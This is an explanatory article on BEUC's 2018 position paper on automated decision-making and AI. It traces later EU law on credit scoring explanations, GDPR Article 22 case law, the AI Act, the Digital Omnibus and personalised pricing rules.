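# BEUC's 2018 paper on automated decision-making and artificial intelligence for consumers

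## The June 2018 paper and what it asks for

BEUC's *Automated Decision Making and Artificial Intelligence* is a 19-page position paper on how consumers are affected when companies let software make decisions about them, such as whether to grant a loan, which offers to show and what price to charge. BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, is a Brussels federation that represents national consumer groups before the EU institutions. It published the paper on 20 June 2018, when the EU had no general law on artificial intelligence.

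A position paper has no legal force. An interest group writes one to tell lawmakers what it wants and why, often before there is a bill. Consumer groups from six countries founded BEUC in 1962, according to BEUC's *Who we are*, and the initials come from its French name. In 2018 it had 43 member groups and an income of about 5.5 million euros. BEUC's *Annual Report 2018* lists an EU operating grant of 1.64 million euros, 30% of that income, and a notice on the paper's last page credits the same grant. So the European Commission, the EU's executive, helped to pay for a paper that criticises it. The grant does not seem to have made BEUC timid, since the paper calls the Commission's AI plans "regrettable" once and "disappointing" twice.

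### Spring 2018

The paper came out 26 days after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply. The GDPR is the EU's main law on personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. It requires an organisation to have a legal ground for using such data, such as consent or a contract. The organisation must also tell people what it does with their data, collect no more than the purpose requires, and be able to prove that it complies. People can ask to see their data, have it erased or object to its use. They can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision, and Article 22 gives them limited protection against decisions made without human involvement.

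BEUC was also answering the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), a policy statement published two months earlier. Much of that text concerns investment in AI, which the Commission wanted to reach at least 20 billion euros, public and private combined, by the end of 2020. The Commission was more tentative about the law. It wrote that consumers should get clear information about AI products and should know whether they are talking to a machine, and that someone should consider how people could have a system's decision checked or corrected. It promised to publish guidance on the existing product liability rules and a report on possible gaps in the safety and liability rules by mid-2019, but it did not promise a bill.

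BEUC replied the same day with a press statement titled *European Commission artificial intelligence plans postpone hard decisions to later* (2018). It agreed that the Commission had identified the right problems, including discrimination and lack of information, but regretted that the Commission had not clearly committed to updating the rules on product safety, liability and consumer rights. The June paper repeats the point at greater length.

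The criticism is slightly unfair to the Commission, which had by then proposed a directive to modernise consumer law. BEUC acknowledges the proposal but thinks it requires too little. Online sellers would have to disclose the main criteria they use to rank offers, but not the relative importance of those criteria or anything about the underlying algorithm. The final directive did add relative importance, according to *Consumer Law as a Tool to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume. Sellers still do not have to reveal in detail how their ranking mechanisms work.

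BEUC cites the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) to support the claim that product liability law cannot deal with robotics and AI. The resolution, which asked the Commission to propose legislation, passed by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the Parliament's summary. Its claim is somewhat narrower than BEUC's. The Parliament accepted that the existing rules apply to damage that robots cause, but considered them insufficient for machines that learn and make their own decisions, where a victim may be unable to identify who should pay.

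### Two definitions

In a footnote, BEUC says automated decision-making (ADM) should be understood "broadly", to include cases where a machine carries out a significant part of the process and a person formally takes the last step. Its example is credit ranking, where the bank has the final word. BEUC's German member, vzbv, made the reason explicit a year later, writing in *Algorithmic Decision Making for the Benefit of Consumers* (2019) that the employee's final decision on a credit score is "often only a formality".

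BEUC defines artificial intelligence more narrowly, as self-learning machines that perform tasks which typically require human intelligence. A bank that scores applicants with a fixed formula therefore uses ADM but not AI. The Commission's definition that spring covered systems that analyse their surroundings and act with some autonomy towards a goal, whether or not they learn.

BEUC defines ADM broadly, but Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Many of the cases BEUC counts as ADM may therefore fall outside the GDPR right it relies on most, a problem it does not fully address. By December 2020, BEUC was saying plainly that the EU rules that let people learn of automated decisions and contest them are "very limited in scope" (*Artificial intelligence must serve not harm consumers*, 2020). The narrow definition of AI matters less, since for most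 of the 2018 paper BEUC writes "AI/ADM" and treats the two as one.

### The argument about information

EU consumer law relies largely on requiring sellers to disclose information. Under the Consumer Rights Directive (a directive is an EU law that each member state writes into its own statutes), a seller must state the product's main characteristics and price before the sale. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids sellers from misleading buyers or withholding essential information. Other directives cover unfair contract terms, guarantees and the display of prices. These laws are designed for a reasonably careful buyer who reads the required disclosures, compares a few offers and picks one.

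BEUC doubts that this buyer can still fill that role. Companies now profile their customers, using personal data to predict what each one will do. A company can estimate from a person's past behaviour which message will persuade them to buy and what time to send it. The person usually does not know the profile exists and cannot opt out of it.

A profile can also determine which products someone sees, in what order and, with personalised pricing, at what price. The accompanying information can be tailored in the same way, which is a problem for the older model. A duty to inform protects buyers partly because everyone receives roughly the same information, which a buyer can compare with a rival's offer or what a neighbour paid. If two people search for health insurance on the same evening, one might get a list with a cheap basic plan at the top. The other, whose recent searches suggest that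 she is worried about an illness, might get a more expensive plan at the top and a paragraph about hospital cover. Everything on both screens may be true and complete, but neither person can tell what the other saw, so they have no common reference point for judging the offer.

A seller could therefore meet every duty to inform and still leave the buyer unprotected. BEUC mostly raises this problem through questions. It asks whether it is realistic to protect people through information that a business has targeted at them, and whether a duty to give buyers the "essential information" means much if no one can reconstruct how a decision was made. It is more definite about the gaps in particular laws. The Consumer Rights Directive did not require sellers to disclose anything about an automated process or an individual price, and the Price Indication Directive did not apply to digital services.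 A consumer who suspected a fault also had to prove it, which gets harder as products get more complex.

Data protection law fills part of the gap. It limits what data a company may collect and how the company may use it, and a company that cannot explain its processing will struggle to obtain valid consent. But the GDPR covers only personal data, and a comparison site may not need any to push the best deal to page four for every visitor. Even where the GDPR applies, it mainly governs how data is handled, while the consumer's complaint may be about the deal. BEUC therefore wants data protection law and consumer law to work together.

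*Consumer Law as a Tool to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* reaches a similar view and goes further, on the grounds that companies use large batches of pseudonymised or anonymised data for most of their machine learning. This somewhat overstates the gap in the GDPR's coverage, because pseudonymised data (records with names replaced by codes) still count as personal data under the regulation.

BEUC argues that information may no longer protect people, yet it asks for more of it, in the form of notices of personalised prices, lists of ranking criteria and explanations of an algorithm's logic. This can be defended, because a buyer who is told that a price is personalised learns something about the seller's method and may look elsewhere, whereas another line about the product would not have that effect. BEUC also makes demands that do not depend on anyone reading anything, such as audits and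 stricter liability. Still, it never says how much it expects disclosure to achieve, and by its own reasoning disclosure might achieve little.

### Benefits and demands

BEUC expects digital assistants to save people time, software that learns a household's habits to cut its electricity bill, and AI to help with medical research, diagnosis and surgery. It also says elderly and disabled people could gain better access to services. It sees a large potential for banks and insurers to cut costs, but asks whether they will pass any of the savings on to consumers.

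The demands are scattered over four boxes and a summary. Put together, they come to roughly this:

| Subject | What BEUC asks for | Kind of request |
|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions | A right to object to them and to contest the result | New right |
| Explanations | Guidance on whether the GDPR already gives a right to one, and a law if it does not | Guidance, then possibly a law |
| Transparency | A duty on companies to explain how an algorithm functions, list ranking criteria and disclose personalised or automated pricing | New duty |
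| Data protection | Full respect for the GDPR, and joint work by data protection and consumer authorities | Use of existing law |
| Consumer law | A check of six directives, and of the rules for health, finance and energy | Review |
| Discrimination | A duty on member states to ensure sanctions, and compensation for victims | New duty |
| Audits | Independent bodies to examine algorithms, with prohibition as a last resort | Principle, details open |
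| Safety | A legal standard for products with embedded software | New rule, after a review |
| Liability | Software to count as a product, and suppliers to answer for harm they contribute to | New rules |
| Competition | No concentration of data in a few companies | Aim, no instrument named |
| The whole field | An "AI Consumer Action Plan" with the necessary changes to the law | Programme |

The requests in the right-hand column vary in how specific they are. On liability, BEUC says which concepts should change. On consumer law, the centre of its argument, it asks policymakers to "analyse" whether the directives are fit for purpose. Its request for an explanation of decisions is stronger in some parts of the paper than in others. In the summary, BEUC says that users should have a right to know how the machine arrived at its result. In the first box of recommendations, it asks for an investigation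 into whether, and when, they should have that right. In a later box, it asks for the right to be put into law if the GDPR turns out not to contain it.

The AI Consumer Action Plan is the broadest and least specific of the demands. BEUC describes it in a single sentence, printed twice, that doesn't list the plan's contents and sets no deadline beyond "asap". BEUC addressed the plan to the next Commission, which took office in 2019. BEUC's *The Regulatory Gap* (2021) reported no known Commission plans to update the body of consumer law. In February 2026, the think tank CERRE, which published *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), was still waiting for a proposal.

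The paper offers little evidence. BEUC argues from legal analysis and from examples, many of them hypothetical, such as smart-meter readings being used in a credit assessment or advertisements for a breakthrough treatment being shown only to people profiled as rich. It names no consumer harmed by an automated decision. Its few figures come from other sources. A Commission inquiry into online retail found that most retailers tracked competitors' prices and that two thirds of those used software to adjust their own. A German finding was that only 15% of consumers would shop through a voice assistant. BEUC presents this as a sign that opacity makes consumers trust companies less, but the figure alone doesn't show why consumers are reluctant.

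BEUC addressed some of this the following year. In a letter to three of the new commissioners, BEUC (2019) cited a vzbv survey in which nearly 80% of consumers wanted authorities to be able to check whether automated decisions are legal. The survey is evidence of public worry, but still not of harm. BEUC's *AI Rights for Consumers* (2019) replaced many of the requests for study with a list of seven rights.

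### Reception and the ARTSY study

On 25 June 2018, a blog on European consumer law called the paper a must-read for anyone interested in new technologies and consumer protection, and singled out its action plan. The notice was a few sentences long and did not assess the paper's argument, so it shows little more than specialist interest.

BEUC's paper is better compared with a study that academics were finishing at the same time. *Consumer law and artificial intelligence* (Jabłonowska, Kuziemski and colleagues, 2018) reports the results of ARTSY, a project on AI and consumer law at the European University Institute in Florence. The institute's repository received the report on 2 August, six weeks after BEUC's paper. Unlike BEUC, the team documented how businesses were using AI, in seven sectors including finance, retail, healthcare and legal services. Its report ends with 25 research questions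 rather than a list of demands like BEUC's.

Palka, Jabłonowska and colleagues (2018), in *Before machines consume the consumers*, agreed with BEUC on a fair amount, including the need to revisit the law on unfair practices and unfair contract terms. They differed from BEUC over pace and method. They thought the problems needed tackling soon, but they warned against rushing to political conclusions and preferred to go case by case. In a later account of its work, the ARTSY Project said there could be no single top-down solution because there was no single "AI challenge". BEUC treats price discrimination as a looming danger, but the team could not tell how far the more advanced forms existed. It knew of one large online marketplace that had reportedly tried the practice and retreated after customers objected. The team still advised policymakers to decide in advance what they would find unacceptable,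 rather than wait for better numbers.

Palka and colleagues also argued that the law should help consumers get their own AI tools, which civil society would have to fight for because business would not supply them. BEUC's list leaves this idea out, though BEUC was already trying one such tool. With researchers from the same institute, it ran Claudette, a program trained to spot doubtful clauses in privacy policies, on the policies of 14 large online companies. BEUC reported that the first results suggested none of the policies fully met the GDPR a month after it began to apply.

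## Refused credit: the right to contest and to an explanation

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan of 5,000 euros. The bank asks a credit agency about her, and the agency's software returns a score of 540. The bank's cut-off is 600, so a clerk sends her a refusal, as he has done with every applicant below 600. This case resembles BEUC's own example of credit ranking, where a bank formally has the final word. Her rights have changed several times since 2018, although the EU has not yet amended the GDPR article at the centre of her case.

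### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from judging a person's behaviour on the basis of automated processing alone. An EU directive of 1995 turned this into a more general right, and the GDPR adopted it.

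The article applies only if there is a decision, if the decision rests "solely" on automated processing, and if it has a legal effect on the person or affects her in a similarly significant way. A legal effect is a change in someone's rights or contracts, such as the cancellation of a contract. A refused loan doesn't obviously do that, but Recital 71 of the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a right by itself.)

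The clerk's role is harder to assess. If any human involvement were enough to avoid Article 22, a bank could avoid it by paying someone to press a button. The EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in February 2018. They said human involvement had to be meaningful, "not a token review", which in their view required a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the result. A clerk who has never departed from the score looks like a token reviewer, but the applicant would need to know his record to tell, and she has only a letter with a name at the bottom.

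A fully automated refusal can be lawful under any of Article 22's three exceptions: the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, the person has given explicit consent, or EU or national law authorises it. BEUC omits the third, which later became important in a German case. A company that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

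Articles 13 and 14 require a company to tell people, without being asked, that it uses automated decision-making of this kind, and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. Article 15 entitles people to the same information on request.

Going by the 2018 text, the applicant could ask the bank for a proper human review if she could show that the clerk's role was a formality. She could also ask the agency for a copy of her data and have it correct any mistakes. But if she asked the agency why she had scored 540, it could answer that it had made no decision about her, since the bank had refused the loan. If she asked the bank, it could answer that it did not know how the agency calculated its scores.

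### The dispute over explanations

BEUC argued that people cannot effectively contest a decision unless they understand how the company reached it. For example, the applicant might have lost 90 points because the agency wrongly recorded a phone bill as unpaid. Without the error, she would have scored 630. If someone tells her this, she can send the receipt. Otherwise, she may write about her salary, even though it was not the reason for the refusal.

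This is a good argument for having a right to an explanation, but it does not show that the GDPR contains one. Recital 71 mentions a right to an explanation of the decision, but Article 22 does not. BEUC relied on the recital and asked for a broad interpretation, while conceding in a footnote that some academics read the law differently. That uncertainty may be why BEUC's demand varies in strength. In the most useful version, BEUC asked for guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and for a new law if the GDPR turned out to give no such right. This would have settled the matter whichever way the Board answered.

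The footnote links to *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*, a 2017 paper by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi. They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining why it produced a particular result. The European Parliament had wanted a right to an explanation in the article itself, but the final text mentions it only in the recital, which suggests that lawmakers deliberately left it out of the binding part. Articles 13 and 14 require companies to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" before any decision exists, so this information can only describe the system. Article 15 uses the same words, and Wachter and her colleagues thought they should have the same meaning there. On this reading, the agency would have to tell the applicant that it considers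 payment history and existing debts, but would not have to tell her about the phone bill.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that the information must be meaningful to the person concerned, who needs it to use her other rights. They also doubted the distinction between explaining the system and explaining the decision. Someone who knows her own inputs and how a scoring model treats each one can often work out why she got her score. Wachter and her colleagues have a real point about the drafting history, but their reading of Article 15 is strained, because people can make a request under that article after a decision, when there is a particular result to explain.

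Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale raised a different objection in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), arguing that a right to an explanation was probably the wrong remedy, whether or not the GDPR contained it. Most people lack the time and expertise to use such a right, and a machine-learning system may not yield a useful explanation. An individual explanation is also a poor way to discover that a system treats a whole group badly. They put more hope in duties on the organisations that build and use the systems, such as impact assessments and certification.

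How far their doubts apply to the example depends on why the applicant was refused. If a phone bill was wrongly recorded, an explanation is very useful to her. If the record is accurate and the model penalises people who have moved house often, she learns why she was refused but has nothing to correct. She could complain that the criterion is unfair, but she'd have no way of knowing how it affects other people. BEUC seems to have seen part of this problem. It warned against a "flood of technical explanations", acknowledged that even developers sometimes struggle to explain their systems, and asked for audits as well.

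### Two judgments from Luxembourg

The Court of Justice of the EU, which has the last word on what EU law means, first dealt with the agency's excuse in a case about SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to give her access to the data and erase some of it. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but it would not reveal the individual factors or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its business customers took the decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to take the matter further, so OQ sued the authority. The administrative court in Wiesbaden then referred the case to the Court of Justice.

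On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice held that an agency's automated calculation of a score is itself a decision under Article 22 if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice also noted that a narrower reading would leave a gap, because the duty to explain the score would fall on the lender, which generally could not explain it, rather than on the agency that understood it.

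The clerk's record of always following the score now helps the applicant, because it shows that the bank draws strongly on the score. Article 22 therefore applies to the agency, and she can ask it for meaningful information about the logic behind her score of 540. The judgment gives no percentage for "strongly", so it would be less clear whether Article 22 applied if the clerk approved, say, a third of the people below 600.

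The Court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, which binds companies even if nobody complains. An agency in SCHUFA's position therefore needs one of the three exceptions. It usually has no contract with the person it scores, and the Wiesbaden court thought that only a German provision on scoring could authorise the practice. Authorisation by law is the third exception, which BEUC's paper omits. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the provision was compatible with the GDPR, and the Court of Justice left that question for the Wiesbaden court to examine.

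In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice established who might have to give an explanation, but said little about what the explanation should contain. That question came up in a dispute over a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria indicated that CK was not creditworthy enough. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not given CK meaningful information about the logic involved. CK tried to have the ruling enforced, but the Vienna authorities refused, and a second Austrian court referred a series of questions to the Court of Justice.

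On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court held that the agency must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's personal data to obtain the result. The explanation must be concise and in a form that CK can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step of the calculation is enough. Much like BEUC, and like Selbst and Powles, the Court reasoned that people need this information to express their point of view and contest the decision. It called this a genuine right to an explanation, found in Article 15 rather than Article 22, where much of the academic dispute had begun.

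The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. The applicant could be told, for example, that she would have scored 630 without the unpaid phone bill. Wachter and Mittelstadt, with Chris Russell, had proposed such "counterfactual explanations" in 2017 as a way to help people without revealing how the model works. The drawback is that several such statements can be true at once. If the applicant would also have passed with a higher salary, an agency could mention only the salary, which would be accurate but leave the error uncorrected.

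BEUC complained that trade secrets help to keep algorithms opaque. Under the 2025 judgment, a company can still invoke trade secrets, but it cannot refuse to answer on that ground alone. It has to submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much to disclose. National law may not replace this weighing with a general rule that excludes access.

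According to Rijo, an Austrian court applied the judgment on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide the required information. Edwards and Veale's doubts still seem fairly well founded. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the judgment in Luxembourg, and few people would pursue a 10-euro phone contract for that long. Later applicants can rely on the judgment without fighting the same case, but they have to know about it.

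### Credit law and the AI Act

Under both judgments, the applicant must first show that the decision was automated enough for Article 22 to apply. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) largely removes this difficulty for loans. Member states had to apply it through national law from 20 November 2026. Its rights arise whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if a clerk made the final decision, and regardless of how often he agreed with the score.

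Under the new directive, the applicant can ask the bank for human intervention. The bank must then clearly explain the assessment to her, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. It must also let her state her view and, if she asks, must review both the assessment and the decision. When it refuses a loan, it must tell her that it used automated processing and how she can contest the outcome. BEUC pointed out in 2018 that the Mortgage Credit Directive already required lenders to disclose automated processing when they rejected an application. The new directive adds the explanation and the review.

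She still has no right to the loan. The bank may review the decision and refuse her again, and it will probably need the agency's help to explain a score it did not calculate. The directive also covers only consumer credit. An ordinary phone subscription like CK's generally falls outside it, so people in that position still depend on the GDPR.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a further right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The person must ask the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The right covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems that the Act lists, including those that assess creditworthiness, if the decision significantly affects the person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. As in the credit directive, the right applies even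 if a human took the final decision.

Article 86 may add little for the applicant. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and the credit directive now largely does. A simple scoring formula written by people may not count as AI under the Act. If the agency runs the system and the bank receives only a number, they could also disagree about which is the deployer.

The date from which Article 86 applies is also uncertain. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, with most of the Act, but the EU has postponed the high-risk rules. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* records that the Council adopted the amending regulation on 29 June 2026. The Commission's proposal for that amendment delayed the part of the Act that defines high-risk systems but not the chapter containing Article 86. On that drafting, one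 could argue that the right already exists, or that it has no effect until the definition applies. An applicant refused a loan this winter would do better to cite the credit directive.

### The Digital Omnibus and Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. The current article begins with a right not to be subject to automated decisions, then lists three exceptions. The new version would instead state that a company may make such decisions only in those three situations. It would also make clear that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. People would keep the rights to human intervention, to state their view and to contest the decision.

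AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected in a position paper on the package that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) also criticised the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Taken literally, "forbidden except in three cases" and "allowed only in three cases" permit the same decisions. The wording could still matter in court, because judges tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly and might read the conditions of a permission more generously. Britain has gone much further. Since February 2026 its law has generally permitted significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards, unless they involve sensitive data.

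The change to "necessary" would have more practical effect. A human can nearly always read a loan file, so if the existence of a human alternative rules out necessity, the contract exception almost never applies. A lender that promises an answer within minutes then has to rely on consent or national law, or employ a clerk like the one in the example. The Commission's version would let the bank openly automate the decision without the clerk. This might help the applicant, since the bank could no longer deny that the decision was automated and would owe her the safeguards. But the safeguards help only people who use them, whereas a strict prohibition also protects those who don't contest a refusal.

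The national governments, which negotiate in the Council, have changed their position more than once. Their first draft appeared to drop the amendment to Article 22, which EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. The EU's data protection authorities had issued a joint opinion on the package in February, and some governments wanted the Council to take more account of it. By April the amendment was back in a milder form. According to an explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the text keeps the article's structure, as critics had wanted, with the right, the prohibition and the existing exceptions. Recital 38 of the draft, however, would preserve much of the Commission's practical point by clarifying that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if automated processing is not the only way to take it. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus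 VII (Digital)* (2026), a note from June, reports no further change to the article or the recital.

Supporters of reform dislike this way of drafting. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a post on a law and economics blog, complained that the Council was trimming the articles and expanding the recitals, which left more power to the regulators whose strict readings had prompted the reform. The complaint concerns the whole package, but it fits Article 22 reasonably well, because a bank that wanted to decide on credit without a clerk could rely more safely on an article than on a recital.

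The governments' ambassadors agreed a negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Press coverage focused on cookies, pseudonymised data and AI training, and it is less clear whether the mandate kept the June wording on automated decisions. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Parliament had no position yet and faced more than 1,000 amendments. In June, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (MLex, 2026) reported that a joint draft by two parliamentary committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee text. Negotiations with the Council cannot begin until Parliament settles its position, which Rudl expected to happen in February 2027.

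## Personalised prices and defective software: updating consumer law

Customers who pay more than others for the same product usually don't know it, unlike people who are refused a loan, and the GDPR may not oblige the seller to tell them. As the law firm Osborne Clarke explains in its guide *Digital Regulation*, the GDPR's specific duty to disclose automated decision-making applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The data protection authorities accepted in their guidelines that a price could have such an effect if it was high enough to keep someone from buying a product, but a few extra euros would hardly qualify. BEUC therefore wanted consumer law to deal with prices and rankings. It also wanted new liability rules for software that causes harm.

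### What a seller can learn

To set a price for one person, a seller needs records of what many people looked at, what price they saw and whether they bought. It uses these to estimate how likely someone with a given profile is to buy at each price. Suppose a product costs the seller 2 euros, and 90% of people with a certain profile buy it at 8 euros but only 60% at 12. The average profit per visitor is 5.40 euros at the lower price and 6 euros at the higher one, so the seller charges these people 12 euros. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025) cites a finding by the US Federal Trade Commission that retailers frequently set individual prices using data ranging from location to mouse movements.

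In 2018 BEUC feared that companies would learn to offer "the exact price a consumer would be able or willing to pay". It was most worried about people with little money or information and people who need a particular product, such as a medicine or health insurance. What someone will pay depends on her alternatives as well as her income. A poor customer who needs a medicine tonight and can reach only one open pharmacy may accept a higher price than a rich customer who can wait until morning.

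A seller can achieve something similar without changing any price, by listing expensive versions first for people who will probably pay for them. This is one reason BEUC objected to opaque rankings. A 2018 Commission study cited by BEUC found that 61% of online shops personalised their offers, for instance by reordering search results. The study did not find consistent evidence of personalised prices, but BEUC says its members have since gathered a lot of it.

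### Three buyers

Suppose a shop with no competitors sells a product that costs it 2 euros a unit. Three people each want one, and the most they would pay is 12, 8 and 5 euros respectively. If the first buyer pays 8, he gains 4 euros of value, the difference between the most he would have paid and the price.

| Prices | Buyers served | Shop's profit | Buyers keep | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 for everyone | 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
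| 8 for everyone | 2 | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 for everyone | 3 | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| 12, 8 and 5, by profile | 3 | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| 8, with a discount to 5 for the third buyer | 3 | 15 | 4 | 19 |

If the shop must set a single price, it charges 8 euros. The third buyer then goes without, even though he would pay 5 euros for something that costs 2 to supply. Economists who defend personalised pricing regard this as waste. With a price for each person, the shop serves all three and the total gain rises from 16 to 19 euros. The people who pay more may also be richer, which would make the scheme much like a student discount. Some products might not exist without the extra profit, because no single price would cover the cost of developing them.

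BEUC's case depends on the column that shows what buyers keep. The shop's profit rises by 7 euros, 3 from serving the third buyer and 4 from charging the first buyer more. The buyers together gain nothing overall, and even the third pays exactly what the product is worth to him. If the first buyer is the customer with one open pharmacy, the comparison with a student discount fails, since the shop is charging her more because she has no choice.

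The 2025 position paper exaggerates when it says that businesses have little incentive to use personalised pricing to lower prices. In the example, the shop earns 3 euros by lowering the price for the third buyer. BEUC's demand is better than this argument, because it would prohibit pricing based on tracking or profiling but still allow price reductions. If the shop keeps its price of 8 euros and gives the third buyer a discount, it serves everyone and the first buyer still keeps his 4 euros.

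But the shop also chooses the list price, so it could set it at 12 euros, describe 8 and 5 as personal discounts, and still make its 19 euros. BEUC's March 2026 checklist, *Towards the Digital Fairness Act*, would allow sellers to compare a price only with the lowest retail price of the past 30 days. That might not help if personal discounts don't count towards the lowest price, because the first buyer really would pay 12.

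### Data and competition

All this assumes that the shop has no competitors. If a rival offers the same product to everyone at 6 euros, and the first buyer knows about it, he will not pay 12, whatever the shop's profile of him shows. BEUC's concern about the concentration of data is therefore directly relevant to prices. It expected firms with large data sets to reach customers at the right moment with the right offer, while firms without such data gradually left the market. Consumers would then face less choice, higher prices and lower quality.

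BEUC did not say how lawmakers should prevent this. The EU has since adopted the Digital Markets Act, which bars the largest platforms from combining personal data from their separate services without the user's consent. It also requires the largest search engines to share some search data with rivals. The Data Act lets people who use connected products, such as cars and appliances, pass the resulting data to another company. Neither law limits how much data a company may hold.

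BEUC also worried about software that sets prices without profiling the customer. The Commission's 2017 e-commerce inquiry had found that two thirds of the online retailers that tracked competitors' prices used software to adjust their own. If two shops sell the same headphones for 80 euros, one would normally win customers by cutting its price to 75. But if the other shop's software matches the cut within seconds, the first shop gains no customers and earns 5 euros less on each pair, so it has little reason to cut its price. According to the inquiry, manufacturers could also use such software to spot retailers that departed from the recommended price.

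EU competition law forbids companies to coordinate their prices but lets each company adapt independently to its rivals' prices. In the Eturas case of 2016, the Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian travel-booking system whose operator had capped agencies' discounts. The Court held that a national court could presume that agencies that knew of the operator's message about the cap had taken part in the coordination, unless they distanced themselves from it. The headphones example involves no such message. However, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in a simulation published in 2020 that pricing algorithms could learn to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. A simulation is much simpler than a real market, but this result makes BEUC's fear more plausible.

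BEUC described how prices could either become uniform through collusion or be personalised on a massive scale. Personalised prices would probably make collusion harder, because software cannot match a price that only one customer sees.

### What sellers must disclose

Directive 2019/2161, which amended four older consumer laws, has applied through national law since May 2022. An online seller must now tell consumers before the sale if it has personalised the price using automated decision-making. BEUC had asked for a broader notice covering "personalised or automated pricing". If software raises a price for everyone every Friday evening, the price is automated but not personalised, so the seller doesn't have to give notice under this rule. BEUC was still asking for notice of such prices in its March 2026 checklist.

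BEUC notes that the seller does not have to disclose what data determined the price. The seller also does not have to disclose what other people paid, so the first buyer in the example would learn that 12 euros is a personalised price but not that it is the highest of the three. The notice may prompt him to log out and try again, but it becomes less useful as more shops display it.

The directive requires sites where people search the offers of several sellers to give their main ranking criteria and the relative importance of each. BEUC had also wanted them to give their reasons for choosing those criteria, but the directive does not require this. A shop that ranks only its own goods is exempt, and general search engines come under a separate regulation.

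The information is also general. A comparison site could truthfully list price, popularity and past activity as its main criteria, in that order, without telling someone looking for health insurance whether her searches about an illness had moved an expensive plan to the top. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, goes a little further by requiring platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommendation systems and, where they offer several options, to let users choose between them.

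### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a regulation that would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and add rules on personalisation, manipulative design and other online practices. According to the Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the old directive dates from a market without personalisation or the data economy. BEUC had made a similar argument in 2018.

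According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 13 of the proposal would restrict personalised pricing based on profiling only if the practice is reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to process any additional personal data to find out. The blog concludes that the ban is narrower than the headlines suggest. If the first buyer in the example is an ordinary adult, the shop could go on charging him 12. A shop might also prefer not to know whether its customers are vulnerable, as long as its software can still predict what they will pay.

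Much also depends on who counts as vulnerable. Article 5 of the proposal refers to disability, age, credulity, or a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgment. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes the recognition of personal circumstances as a source of vulnerability as progress, but leaves open whether the proposal protects consumers well enough against personalised prices.

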